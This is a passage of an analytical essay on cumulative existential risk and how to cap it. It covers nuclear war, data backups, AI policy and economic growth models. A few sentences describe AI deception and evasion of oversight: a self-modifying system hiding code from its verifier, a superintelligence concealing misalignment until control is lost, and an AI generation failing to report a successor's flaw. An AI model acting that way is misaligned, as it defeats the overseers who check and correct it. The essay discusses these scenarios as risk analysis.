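| 20% | 40.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Avenhaus and colleagues stress that the yearly reduction matters more than the starting point. Without a yearly reduction, a hundredfold lower starting hazard only delays the catastrophe. Once the hazard is falling, a lower starting point can make up for a slower reduction. A society that starts at 1% and cuts the hazard by 10% a year faces about the same total risk as one that starts at 0.1% and cuts it by 1% a year.

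Eventual catastrophe can still be certain when the hazard falls every year, if the reductions shrink too quickly. Suppose people cut the hazard by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 5% in the third, and keep halving the cut each year. The hazard ends up at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … of its starting value, which is about 65%. A hazard that started at 1% would never fall below 0.65%. This could easily happen if people adopted the cheapest and most effective safety measures first and found less to improve each year.

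Survival can remain possible even if the yearly cuts in hazard shrink, as long as they shrink slowly enough. If one society cuts its hazard by a fraction 2/t in year t, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t², which is fast enough. If another cuts by 1/t, its hazard falls as 1/t, which is too slow. By year 100, the first society is cutting its hazard by 2% a year and the second by 1%. An observer who saw only that year's cuts could not tell which society had a chance of surviving forever.

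The same distinction applies to a declining schedule, in which each yearly limit is smaller than the last. If regulators started with a limit of 0.1% and lowered it by 1% of its value every year, the limits would add up to 10% over all future time. If they instead set each limit at 0.1% divided by the number of years since the rule began, the limits would also fall every year, but they would add up to infinity.

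### Are the years independent?

During the Cold War, Hellman's *Nuclear War* compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette, with every small war, false alarm and stray missile counting as a pull of the trigger. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chamber revolver has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month and is certain to die eventually.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who was in charge of nuclear nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, objected to this kind of reasoning. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) explains that advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons often compare the risk of war to repeated coin flips. Coin flips are independent, but Nye thinks human affairs are more like loaded dice, because one result can change the odds of the next. In his example, the high risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 frightened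 leaders and taught them to be more careful, which made war less likely in 1963.

He is probably right about 1963, but the survival formula still holds when one year's risk depends on what happened in earlier years. Each hazard is conditional on survival so far, so it already includes the effect of anything people have learned. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 30% in 1962, and that the crisis lowered the chance for 1963 from 2% to 0.5%. The formula uses the lower figure for 1963, so the chance of surviving both years was 0.7 × 0.995, or about 69.7%.

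Nye can fairly challenge the assumption that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year. But his objection avoids the conclusion that war is inevitable only if learning reduces the annual risk fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. If leaders learned something from every crisis but never got the risk below 0.01% a year, nuclear war would still be certain in the long run.

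One year can also make later years more dangerous. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the risk of nuclear war from false alarms and other mishaps and found that it rose sharply in the later Cold War. In his model, leaders from about 1976 were under pressure to launch on warning, meaning to fire their missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them. He estimated that the expected risk of war through a mishap would have been 18.0% if the earlier conditions had lasted for all 44 years of the Cold War, and 70.7% if the later conditions had. He also estimated that a crisis like the Cuban one would have carried a 36.9% chance of war in the later period, compared with 14.1% when it happened.

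These figures depend heavily on judgment. Lundgren assumes an 80% chance of war if leaders in a crisis mistook a false missile warning for a real attack. He puts the total risk of war from crises and mishaps during the Cold War at 44.3%, but halving or doubling his main assumptions can produce figures from 7.3% to 91.2%. The increase is easier to believe than its size, since leaders with fifteen minutes or less to decide have little time to discover a mistake. If he is right that the hazard increased, the lessons of 1962 did not stop it from rising again within about fifteen years.

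Nye's article also repeats the abolitionists' mistaken claim that a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The same mistake appears in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an earlier and shorter version of his case in The Strategist. There are 200 periods of 40 years in 8,000 years, so the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. It would take about 18,300 years to reach 99%.

Nye also relays the argument that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. This is true, but the total risk would stay well below 100%. Starting from 1%, the annual risks would add up to 2%, and the chance that a nuclear war ever happened would be just under 2%. By contrast, Hellman argued that a single cut in the world's arsenals, from 50,000 weapons to 25,000, would not make nuclear war any less inevitable. If such a cut halved the annual risk and left it there, the expected time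 to war would double, but war would still be certain eventually.

Nye himself relies on the same mathematics. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated in 1985 that if the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by 20% each year, the total risk for all time is 5%. Nye thinks we can live moral lives with that probability. Garwin's figure is about right (the exact total is 4.9%), but the schedule is demanding, because the risk must fall a thousandfold about every 31 years. If the risk had been 1% in 1985, it would need to be about one in a million per year by 2026.

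Hellman thought war was inevitable only if the world stayed on its existing course, and he wanted nations to reduce each of the small risks that made up that course. He and Nye therefore agree that the outcome depends on whether people keep lowering the risk of war, but they disagree about how far deterrence allows them to lower it.

The risks in different years can also be linked because nobody knows the true hazard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI carries no risk of terminal catastrophe and a 50% chance that it carries a risk of 1% every year. Each safe year makes the first possibility more likely, so a sensible observer's estimate of the hazard would fall from 0.5% in the first year to about 0.27% after a century and 0.007% after 500 years, even though AI itself had not become any safer. These estimates have a finite sum, and the chance of surviving forever is 50%, which is the chance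 that AI carries no risk.

The result changes if the observer is sure that there is some constant risk and considers every rate between zero and 1% a year equally likely. The chance of survival is then about 10% after 1,000 years and 1% after 10,000. Both are higher than under a constant 0.5% a year, because in the futures that last longest the true rate is usually low. But the estimated hazard after t years falls only as 1/t, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. If the hazard is constant, there is a chance of surviving forever only if the observer gives some probability to a hazard of exactly zero.

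### Backup copies

Eubanks's scheme for preserving data, in which someone adds a drive every year and replaces any that fail, shows how a hazard could halve every year. Suppose each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. With one drive in the first year, the chance of losing everything is 1/2. With two drives in the second year it is 1/4, and with three in the third it is 1/8. The chance that the data lasts forever is

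1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 28.9%

This is surprisingly good for such unreliable drives. Eubanks puts the years at risk at 1.79, so keeping the data forever is about as risky as keeping it on a single drive for less than two years. Most of the danger comes at the start. The data has a 32.8% chance of lasting three years, and if it does, it has an 88% chance of lasting forever.

The number of copies can grow much more slowly than this. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that growth with the logarithm of time is enough, provided it is not too slow. With the same 50% failure rate, the total hazard is finite if there are about 17 copies in year 1,000 and 34 in year one million, growing at the same logarithmic rate throughout. If there are only about 10 copies in year 1,000 and 20 in year one million, the hazard falls only as 1/t and the total is infinite.

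If the risk to each copy is falling, two copies may be enough. Suppose each has a 10%/t chance of being lost in year t, and someone replaces either one if it is lost. A single copy would certainly be lost eventually. The chance of losing both in year t is 10%/t multiplied by itself, or 1%/t², which gives the pair a 98.4% chance of lasting forever.

These results depend on the copies failing for separate reasons. If half of the copies always fail together and the rest fail independently, the scheme needs only about twice as many copies. But a constant chance of losing every copy at once, as in Eubanks's example of the comet strike, still makes eventual loss certain. If such an event had a 0.1% yearly chance, the data in the first example would have only about a 10.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

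Sandberg and Armstrong expect common causes to dominate in practice. Some come from inside the scheme, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. Independent management systems can help with these, and their number should also grow over time. Other common causes come from outside the scheme. Past a certain point, they make up nearly all the remaining risk, so further copies reduce it very little.

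Settlements on other planets might protect humanity from an asteroid that hit Earth, but they would protect it less from a hostile AI system that could travel or send signals to them. Life on Earth has lasted by being many, but Eubanks thinks a civilization must depend on being smart. It has to predict dangers before it meets them and keep getting better at this, because a rule that has always worked may fail. He imagines an environment in which every odd-numbered turn is safe until turn 999, which is fatal. A player who had learned the rule from the first 998 turns would have no warning.

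### If the future has an end

The finite-sum condition assumes an endless future, which may not be physically possible. Sandberg and Armstrong note that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, including any backup copy. If there is a last possible year, the sum of the hazards up to that year is finite, and even a constant hazard leaves some chance of surviving until then.

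Michael Aird, commenting on Ord's example, supposes that humanity will reach some insurmountable limit in a trillion years, such as the death of the last stars. If humanity holds existential risk at 1 in 100 trillion a year until then, the total risk is about 1%. The annual risk never has to fall in this case because it is low enough from the start, at 100 billion times smaller than a rolling limit of 0.1% a year.

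Whether the infinite sum converges matters less if the future is finite. A hazard of 1%/t in year t makes catastrophe certain in the limit, but it leaves a 75% chance of surviving a trillion years. A hazard that starts at 10% and falls by 1% of its value each year has a finite sum, yet it leaves only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of surviving that long. A regulator should add up the hazards over the period that matters and prefer the smaller total.

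## The case for one finite risk budget for all time

Permanent survival depends on the sum of all future hazards, so one response is to limit that sum directly. Ord argues for this in *The Precipice*, where he considers existential risk from every source, including AI. He counts a collapse or a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never recover from it, so everything in his category is terminal.

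### Risk as a non-renewable resource

Ord aims for what he calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He thinks zero risk is impossible and that pursuing it could do harm. He wants a "strict risk budget over our entire future", and describes risk as a non-renewable resource that each generation should use with great care.

Suppose humanity wants at least a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If people take a 4% risk this century, all later generations combined can take at most 6.25%. Even if later generations took no risk at all, the chance of permanent survival, as we judge it today, could not rise above 96%, because they cannot cancel a risk that earlier people ran.

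A low but constant risk also uses up the budget. Ord says 1% a century would be an excellent start, and it is far below his estimate of about one in six for the present century. But at 1% a century, the total risk would pass 10% within eleven centuries and keep climbing towards 100%. Ord calls such futures unsustainable. His estimate for this century also implies that humanity is on course to exceed a 10% budget before 2100, so he wants people to cut the immediate dangers and build lasting safeguards at the same time.

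A lifetime cap differs most from a rolling limit when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a developer releases an AI system that nobody can later withdraw, and that it adds a one-in-a-million risk of terminal catastrophe every year. Under a rolling limit of 0.1% a year, the release takes up a thousandth of each year's allowance, and a regulator would probably approve it. Over 100,000 years, the same system carries a cumulative risk of about 9.5%. A regulator working to a lifetime cap of 10% would have to count all of that risk, nearly the whole cap, on the day of the release, and would refuse.

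### Dividing the budget among generations

An endless line of generations cannot divide a finite risk budget into equal positive shares. Shares of 0.1% a century would use up a 10% budget in about 100 centuries, and shares of one in a million would use it up in about 100,000 centuries. The shares must therefore shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds the budget.

If the future has a known end, each century can get an equal share of the budget, but those shares must be tiny if the future is very long. Nearly equal shares in an endless schedule must also be tiny. For example, if each century's share of a 10% budget were 0.01% smaller than the one before, the first and hundredth centuries would receive almost the same amount, but the first would be allowed only a 0.001% risk.

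Ord's schedule, which starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, spreads risk much less evenly. The hundredth century is allowed a risk of only about 3 in 10 million. If people then discovered a technology with great benefits and a one in a million risk of ending humanity, they would have to refuse it, although their distant ancestors had accepted ten thousand times as much risk.

Later generations' smaller shares are less unfair than they look, because a smaller share means less danger as well as less freedom to take risks. Early generations also impose their risks on everyone who follows. A catastrophe in the first century would prevent people in the hundredth from ever living, but later generations cannot endanger earlier ones. If anything, this is a reason for early generations to take less risk than such a schedule allows.

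Ord responds to the worry about later burdens by arguing that the risk can keep falling without each generation having to try harder than the last. Some work done now lowers the risk in many later periods, such as researching existential risk, building institutions to manage it, and making civilization more patient and prudent. He also suggests that there may be only a limited number of new dangers for people to invent.

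This reply depends on how long the gains last. If each century's work permanently cuts the risk by a tenth, the same effort each century produces Ord's falling schedule. But if each cut lasted only for the century in which people made it, people in the schedule's twenty-third century would have to cut the risk tenfold by themselves.

The gains could also fade slowly, as officials forget why a rule exists or a treaty loses members. Suppose each century loses a tenth of the protection it inherited and then cuts the risk by a tenth. Protection levels off at the equivalent of ten such cuts, so a risk that began at 1% never falls below about 0.35%. Catastrophe would then be certain eventually, even though every generation had acted to reduce the risk. Ord may be right about knowledge, which people can write down and copy, but lasting gains seem harder to believe in for institutions, which need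 continual upkeep.

Later generations would also have to keep counting risks that humanity had already survived. People in the second century of Ord's schedule might reason that the first century's 1% is behind them, so they are in the same position as the people who wrote the schedule and can start again at 1%. This seems harmless only if they assume that later generations won't do the same. If every generation restarts, the hazard stays at 1% a century and the lifetime budget becomes a rolling limit.

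### The ruin argument

Some writers reject even a small risk budget. The best known is the risk theorist Nassim Taleb. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish harm from ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler who loses some money can win it back, but a gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing. Extinction is ruin for a species, and Taleb and colleagues hold that policymakers should rule out any action that could cause human extinction, whatever the probability.

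Taleb and colleagues argue in part from repetition. A one in ten thousand risk of ruin may seem reasonable as a single event. After people survive it, the next such risk will seem just as reasonable, and so will the one after that. If people keep taking these risks, ruin is eventually certain. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

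That conclusion holds only if the risks people go on taking have an infinite sum. The argument shows that a regulator cannot judge a risk properly by looking at it once, because whatever justifies taking it today will usually justify taking it again next year. It does not rule out a finite number of exposures or a series of shrinking ones, and Ord's budget allows both.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful, because they measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which exceeds the possible gains, since they take those to be finite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore rule out every action that carries any risk of ruin, and they say it is no longer a useful method.

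Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it hard to choose between options. A one in a trillion risk of ruin and a 50% risk would have the same infinite expected loss, so a regulator would have no reason to prefer the safer of two designs. Refusing to act can also risk ruin. If an AI system might help stop an extinction-level pandemic, both building it and banning it would have an infinite expected loss.

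The claim that the loss from ruin outweighs any possible gain also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If humanity faced a constant 1% risk per century from other causes, its expected future would be about 100 centuries, and losing it would be very bad but not infinitely so. The loss is infinite only if humanity has some chance of an endless future. In that case, by the same reasoning, a benefit that lasted forever, such as a cure for a disease, would also be infinite.

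Taleb and colleagues consider some classes of risk to have practically zero probability, citing life's survival through three billion years of natural variation. But someone must decide how small a probability counts as practically zero, and the argument from repetition applies to that decision too. If people treated a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as zero and ran that risk every year, they would have a 63% chance of ruin over a billion years.

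The distinction Taleb and colleagues draw between local and global harm is more useful. They would allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, since an accident would do limited damage and engineers have studied the risks closely. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, on the grounds that these can spread uncontrollably. By the same test, a chess program needs only ordinary risk management. An AI system that could end humanity would fall under the precautionary rule, and its developers would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe. They add that doubts about a risk model are a reason for more caution, because an unreliable model could understate the chance of ruin. A regulator can accept both points without treating any harm as infinitely bad.

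### Safe forever or not built

The strictest position is that nobody should build an AI system able to end humanity, because such a system would have to stay safe forever. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended it for years. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concludes that people can hope to make AI safer but never completely safe. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the possible harm is existential.

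Roman Yampolskiy makes the argument about time himself in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024. He compares controlling superintelligence, or AI superior to all humans in all domains, to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and he concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". Developers may do a good job with the next few models, he says, but the systems will keep improving, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and a new credit card, but he argues that an existential risk allows only one chance, so the software would need to have no bugs at first and then none for a hundred years or more.

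Yampolskiy once proposed proving mathematically that AI systems are safe. He now thinks more resources can raise confidence to 99.9% and beyond, but never to 100%. The program that checks a proof is also software that someone has to check. A system that rewrites itself could also store part of its code where the checker doesn't read it.

He adds that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would eventually run into a bug. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each carried an independent risk of catastrophe, the risk per decision would have to be about 3 × 10⁻²¹ to keep the total risk at 1%. This probably overstates the difficulty, because one system's decisions are not independent. Nearly all of them may be safe together if the system's goals are sound, and the danger from unsound goals may come from a few decisions that share a cause.

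*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his case as numbered premises, including one he leaves unstated: nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. That is plausible, but catastrophe follows only if some bugs are fatal and the chance of a fatal one does not fall fast enough.

Permanent survival does not require a 100% guarantee, which Yampolskiy is right to say is out of reach. Suppose developers could be 99% sure of getting through the first year safely, 99.9% sure of the second and 99.99% sure of the third, with another nine every year after that. They would never reach 100%, but humanity would have about a 98.9% chance of surviving forever. Yampolskiy's stronger point is that each extra nine takes far more resources than the last, while the system being checked keeps changing. If he is right about the resources, people will eventually stop adding nines, and the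 annual risk will stay above some fixed level. Whether that happens is a question of engineering and economics, which no theorem about perfect verification can settle.

Another answer is that most errors do not have to be fatal. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) defines safety as lasting human control over irreversible decisions, critical resources and the expansion of AI systems, and rejects permanently eliminating error as the goal. Engineers could then tolerate many bugs, as long as no single system could take an irreversible step. The task would be smaller, but human control over irreversible decisions would still have to last forever, and it would have its own yearly chance of failing.

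The argument may apply to more than AI. *Designing for perpetual control* describes advanced AI as a machine that keeps learning and so keeps changing, and asks what happens if only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe. A reply to the essay points out that humanity also seems to be a perpetual learning machine, and could destroy itself with its inventions. If so, a ban on superintelligence would remove one hazard without making the total risk over all time finite. Removing that hazard is still a good reason for a ban if the hazard is large, but a ban would not be enough for Ord's existential security.

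Yampolskiy's practical case rests partly on his view that narrow systems, built for one purpose such as predicting how proteins fold, could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. If that is true, accepting even a small existential risk from general systems would bring little extra benefit, and we can reject it by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. But in a later interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that the definition of a narrow system becomes fuzzy with large neural networks and that sufficiently advanced narrow systems tend to become more general.

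He also admits in that interview that his argument could contain a mistake. In 2024 he proposed a pause that would last until developers could show certain safety capabilities, and would become permanent if they never could. By about September 2026, when he appeared on The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, he favoured a permanent ban over a pause. The same episode presents his 99% chance of extinction as a claim that safety is impossible rather than a calibrated forecast, so we should not convert it into a yearly hazard.

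Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also oppose building superintelligence, but they expect disaster soon after someone builds the first one. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), humans lose control of it by default. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out their reasoning as a chain of claims. Near the end, the AI conceals its misalignment until humans have lost control, and the first lethal failure is final. This argument does not depend on small risks building up over centuries. Lawfare considers the argument unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence.

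Their claim is also narrower than Yampolskiy's in that it covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's older objection that people who call safe AI theoretically impossible are making a claim about every possible design of mind. Yampolskiy is looking for a proof of impossibility, while Yudkowsky used "impossible" to mean that he could see no way to do something.

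Of the two arguments, only Yampolskiy's gives a regulator a reason to choose a lifetime cap over a rolling limit. If building the first superintelligence carried a 50% risk of terminal catastrophe, a rolling limit of 0.1% a year and a lifetime cap of 10% would both forbid it. If the superintelligence instead carried a risk of 0.1% a year for as long as it ran, the rolling limit would allow it forever, but the lifetime cap would allow it for only about 105 years.

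### How much of the total can people control now?

A lifetime budget covers the risks of people who will live thousands or millions of years from now. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that people alive today mostly control the risk in nearby periods and have much less control over cumulative risk.

Thorstad criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom infers that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, which is much larger than it sounds. He calculates that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century can be no more than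 about 1.6 in a million. (His formula gives about 1.84 in a million, but this does not affect his point.) Many writers on the subject put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, which is about 100,000 times higher.

Thorstad doubts that anything we do today could lower the risk in distant centuries by so much. Later generations would have to make most of the reductions, and he gives several reasons to expect them not to. Reaching the very low risk levels required might demand large sacrifices. Each generation would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, people tend to be impatient and only moderately altruistic, and nobody can punish a generation that is not yet born. He calculates that if the present generation runs a 10% risk, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Even that would not restore the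 budget, since the chance of permanent survival would still be at most 90%.

His 1.6 in a million assumes that the risk is the same in every century. Suppose we are almost sure that the risk will stay at 10% a century forever, but we think there is a one in a million chance that it will fall to zero after this century. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about 0.9 in a million, which is 90 times the chance in Thorstad's example. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes the related complaint that he pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Thorstad recognizes that a lasting fall in risk would change his conclusions, but he doubts that one is coming.

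*Extinction risk and longtermism* also argues that superintelligence may be a single trial. Either it ends humanity when it arrives, or we survive the transition and that danger is over. On this view, nearly all the cumulative risk from superintelligence falls in one period, and the people alive then control that risk. Thorstad's distinction between nearby and cumulative risk would then matter little for AI, although it would still matter for dangers that recur.

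By Thorstad's own figures, safety work is worth much more if its effects last. He considers a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. If total existential risk is 20% a century, then on his most favourable assumptions about biological risk, the programme costs $50 to $200 per year of life saved if the cut applies in every century, and $250 to $1,000 if it applies only in the first. The lasting cut is therefore worth about five times as much as the temporary one. If total risk is only 1% a century, it is worth about 100 times as much, because humanity can expect to survive for more centuries. So the institutions and research that Ord recommends become more valuable as the world becomes safer, provided their effects last.

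Thorstad's objection is strongest against promises that humanity will keep to a budget for a million years, and weaker against using a budget to judge decisions made today. The present generation can limit the risk it takes and refuse to release systems that would endanger every later century and that nobody could withdraw.

Thorstad also asks how we may ethically bind later generations, who had no say in the agreement. A strict lifetime cap or a permanent ban on superintelligence would bind them, but they could repeal either if they thought it too cautious. They could do nothing, however, about a dangerous AI system that their ancestors had irreversibly released.

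## The case that the danger is temporary

A fully used rolling limit makes catastrophe certain only if it stays in force forever. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to pass within decades or centuries, so in their view the limit only has to last until then. If developers ran a 0.1% risk in each of the next 30 years and AI were completely safe afterward, the total risk would be about 3%, however long humanity lasted.

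The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to restrain its use. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a lasting low level. Any fixed level of risk above zero still makes catastrophe certain eventually, so to survive permanently, people would have to keep reducing the risk after the perilous period ended.

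### State risk and step risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a condition. A large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk arises once, during the move from one condition to another. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction seems to originate in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

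People who face a state risk have a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as they can. A step risk generally gives them no reason to hurry or delay, because the total risk does not usually depend on how long the transition takes. Delay helps only if people use the time to make the step safer.

If the danger from AI is confined to a single step, the total risk is finite however long the future is. If the arrival of superintelligence carried a 10% risk of terminal catastrophe and AI carried no risk afterward, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving AI, whether for a thousand years or a trillion. The hazard would be 10% in one year and zero in every other, which meets the finite-sum condition.

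But the condition that follows a step may have its own state risk. People would live alongside superintelligent systems that someone could steal or misuse, or whose goals could drift. If the 10% step led to a lasting hazard of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving both the step and the next 10,000 years would be about 33%. The case for a temporary limit therefore depends on the world being extremely safe after the transition, as well as on people surviving the transition itself.

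### When every new generation is a step

AI developers release a more capable generation of models every year or so, and each generation could be a step. The finite-sum condition would then apply to generations instead of years, so an endless series of steps, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, would make catastrophe certain. If a new generation arrived every two years, the risk would average about 0.5% a year, and a regulator could not easily tell it from a state risk using yearly figures.

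The steps might become safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, covers a similar case with brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. If emulations came first, a second transition might follow, from emulations to AI. Bostrom expects that second transition to be less explosive, because emulations would already be fast and numerous. He also thinks AI would probably be easier to control if its controllers were closer to it in ability. He is unsure whether the two transitions together would be safer than going straight to AI.

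The same reasoning could apply to generations of AI, with each one helping people to check the next. If the first step carried a 5% risk and each later step carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would be about 9.7%, even with infinitely many steps. But this would work only if the checkers were reliable. A generation with a hidden flaw might pass it on to its successor or fail to report it there, and the risk would then be unlikely to halve at each step.

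The series could also end. Scientists might reach a limit on how capable AI can be, governments might ban further progress, or an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals people intended, might stop anyone from building a dangerous successor. Each of these would have to last, because a ban that failed after 200 years would only postpone the next step.

### Growing out of danger

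Economists have asked whether ordinary economic growth could end the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. The hazard is above zero at every level and reflects both the dangers that technology creates, such as engineered pathogens, and the protections it provides, such as vaccines. Permanent survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the hazard to eventually fall towards zero as technology advances.

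Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk by technology level instead of by year. If δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−X). Dividing by the speed accounts for how long humanity spends at each level. Suppose the world has to cross a stretch of technology where the hazard is 0.1% a year. If the crossing takes 100 years, the risk is 9.5%. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the risk is 4.9%. People alive at the time might see the yearly risk rise sooner because of the faster progress, even though it lowers the total.

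If technology stops advancing, humanity faces the same positive hazard every year, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnology risks again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

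This leaves open whether stopping AI would be a mistake. The model assumes that every level of technology is dangerous, and its result concerns only whether catastrophe ever happens, not when. If humanity stopped just short of superintelligence and then faced a 0.001% chance of catastrophe each year, it would last 100,000 years on average. A ban on one technology would also leave the rest free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

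Permanently faster growth can make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard is 1% divided by the level of technology. If the level after t years is t, the hazard is 1%/t, and catastrophe is certain. If the level is t², the hazard is 1%/t², and humanity has a 98.4% chance of surviving forever. A temporary burst of growth could not do this, because it would remove only a finite amount of hazard from an infinite total.

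### Paying for safety

Nothing in this first model explains why advanced technology should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The most that society can consume is A, the level of technology, and the planner chooses the share x that it actually consumes. The hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. The exponent α is above zero, so at any given x, better technology makes the world more dangerous. The exponent β is larger than α, which means that society can reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption steady and putting all its gains from growth into safety. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles, the hazard doubles. If the planner also halves x, so that consumption stays the same, the hazard falls to a quarter of that, or half of its original level. If β were not larger than α,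 people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilization by other means.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor, extra consumption improves their lives a great deal, and the future they stand to lose is worth less than it will be later. The hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, each gain in consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable. The planner therefore gives up more consumption for safety, and eventually the hazard falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one as countries grow richer.

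The hazard falls fast enough for permanent survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this drop with a number, γ, where doubling consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ. They prove that the chance of surviving forever is above zero if γ is greater than 1, and zero otherwise.

This is because the planner weighs the benefit of consuming more against the harm from the added hazard. Consuming 1% more brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, but it also raises the hazard by a fixed percentage. The harm from that increase is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as people grow richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard must shrink to keep the harm equal to the benefit. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the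 value of the future grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to avoid eventual catastrophe.

The table applies their formulas with the values they use in a simulation: α = 1, β = 2, and 2% a year for both technology growth and the discount rate.

| γ | What the hazard does in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
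|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| 1.5 | Falls by about 0.4% of its value each year | Above zero |
| 2 | Falls by about 0.7% of its value each year | Above zero |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65%. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration and not a forecast.

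The danger in this simulation is temporary only in a loose sense. In the long run the hazard takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. The planner also has to keep tightening the rules. The share of possible consumption that people enjoy eventually falls by about 70% every century, although their actual consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. Technology never becomes less dangerous, so if society relaxed its efforts after the peak, the hazard would rise again.

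Growth must also stay fast enough to support all this. With the same values, permanent survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power of time, but if the percentage growth rate kept falling, technology could grow too slowly, and catastrophe would then be certain even though progress never stopped.

### When faster progress raises the risk

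Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own case for growth. Suppose safety policies and tools improve on a timetable that faster technology cannot speed up, and the hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−2), or 13.5%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

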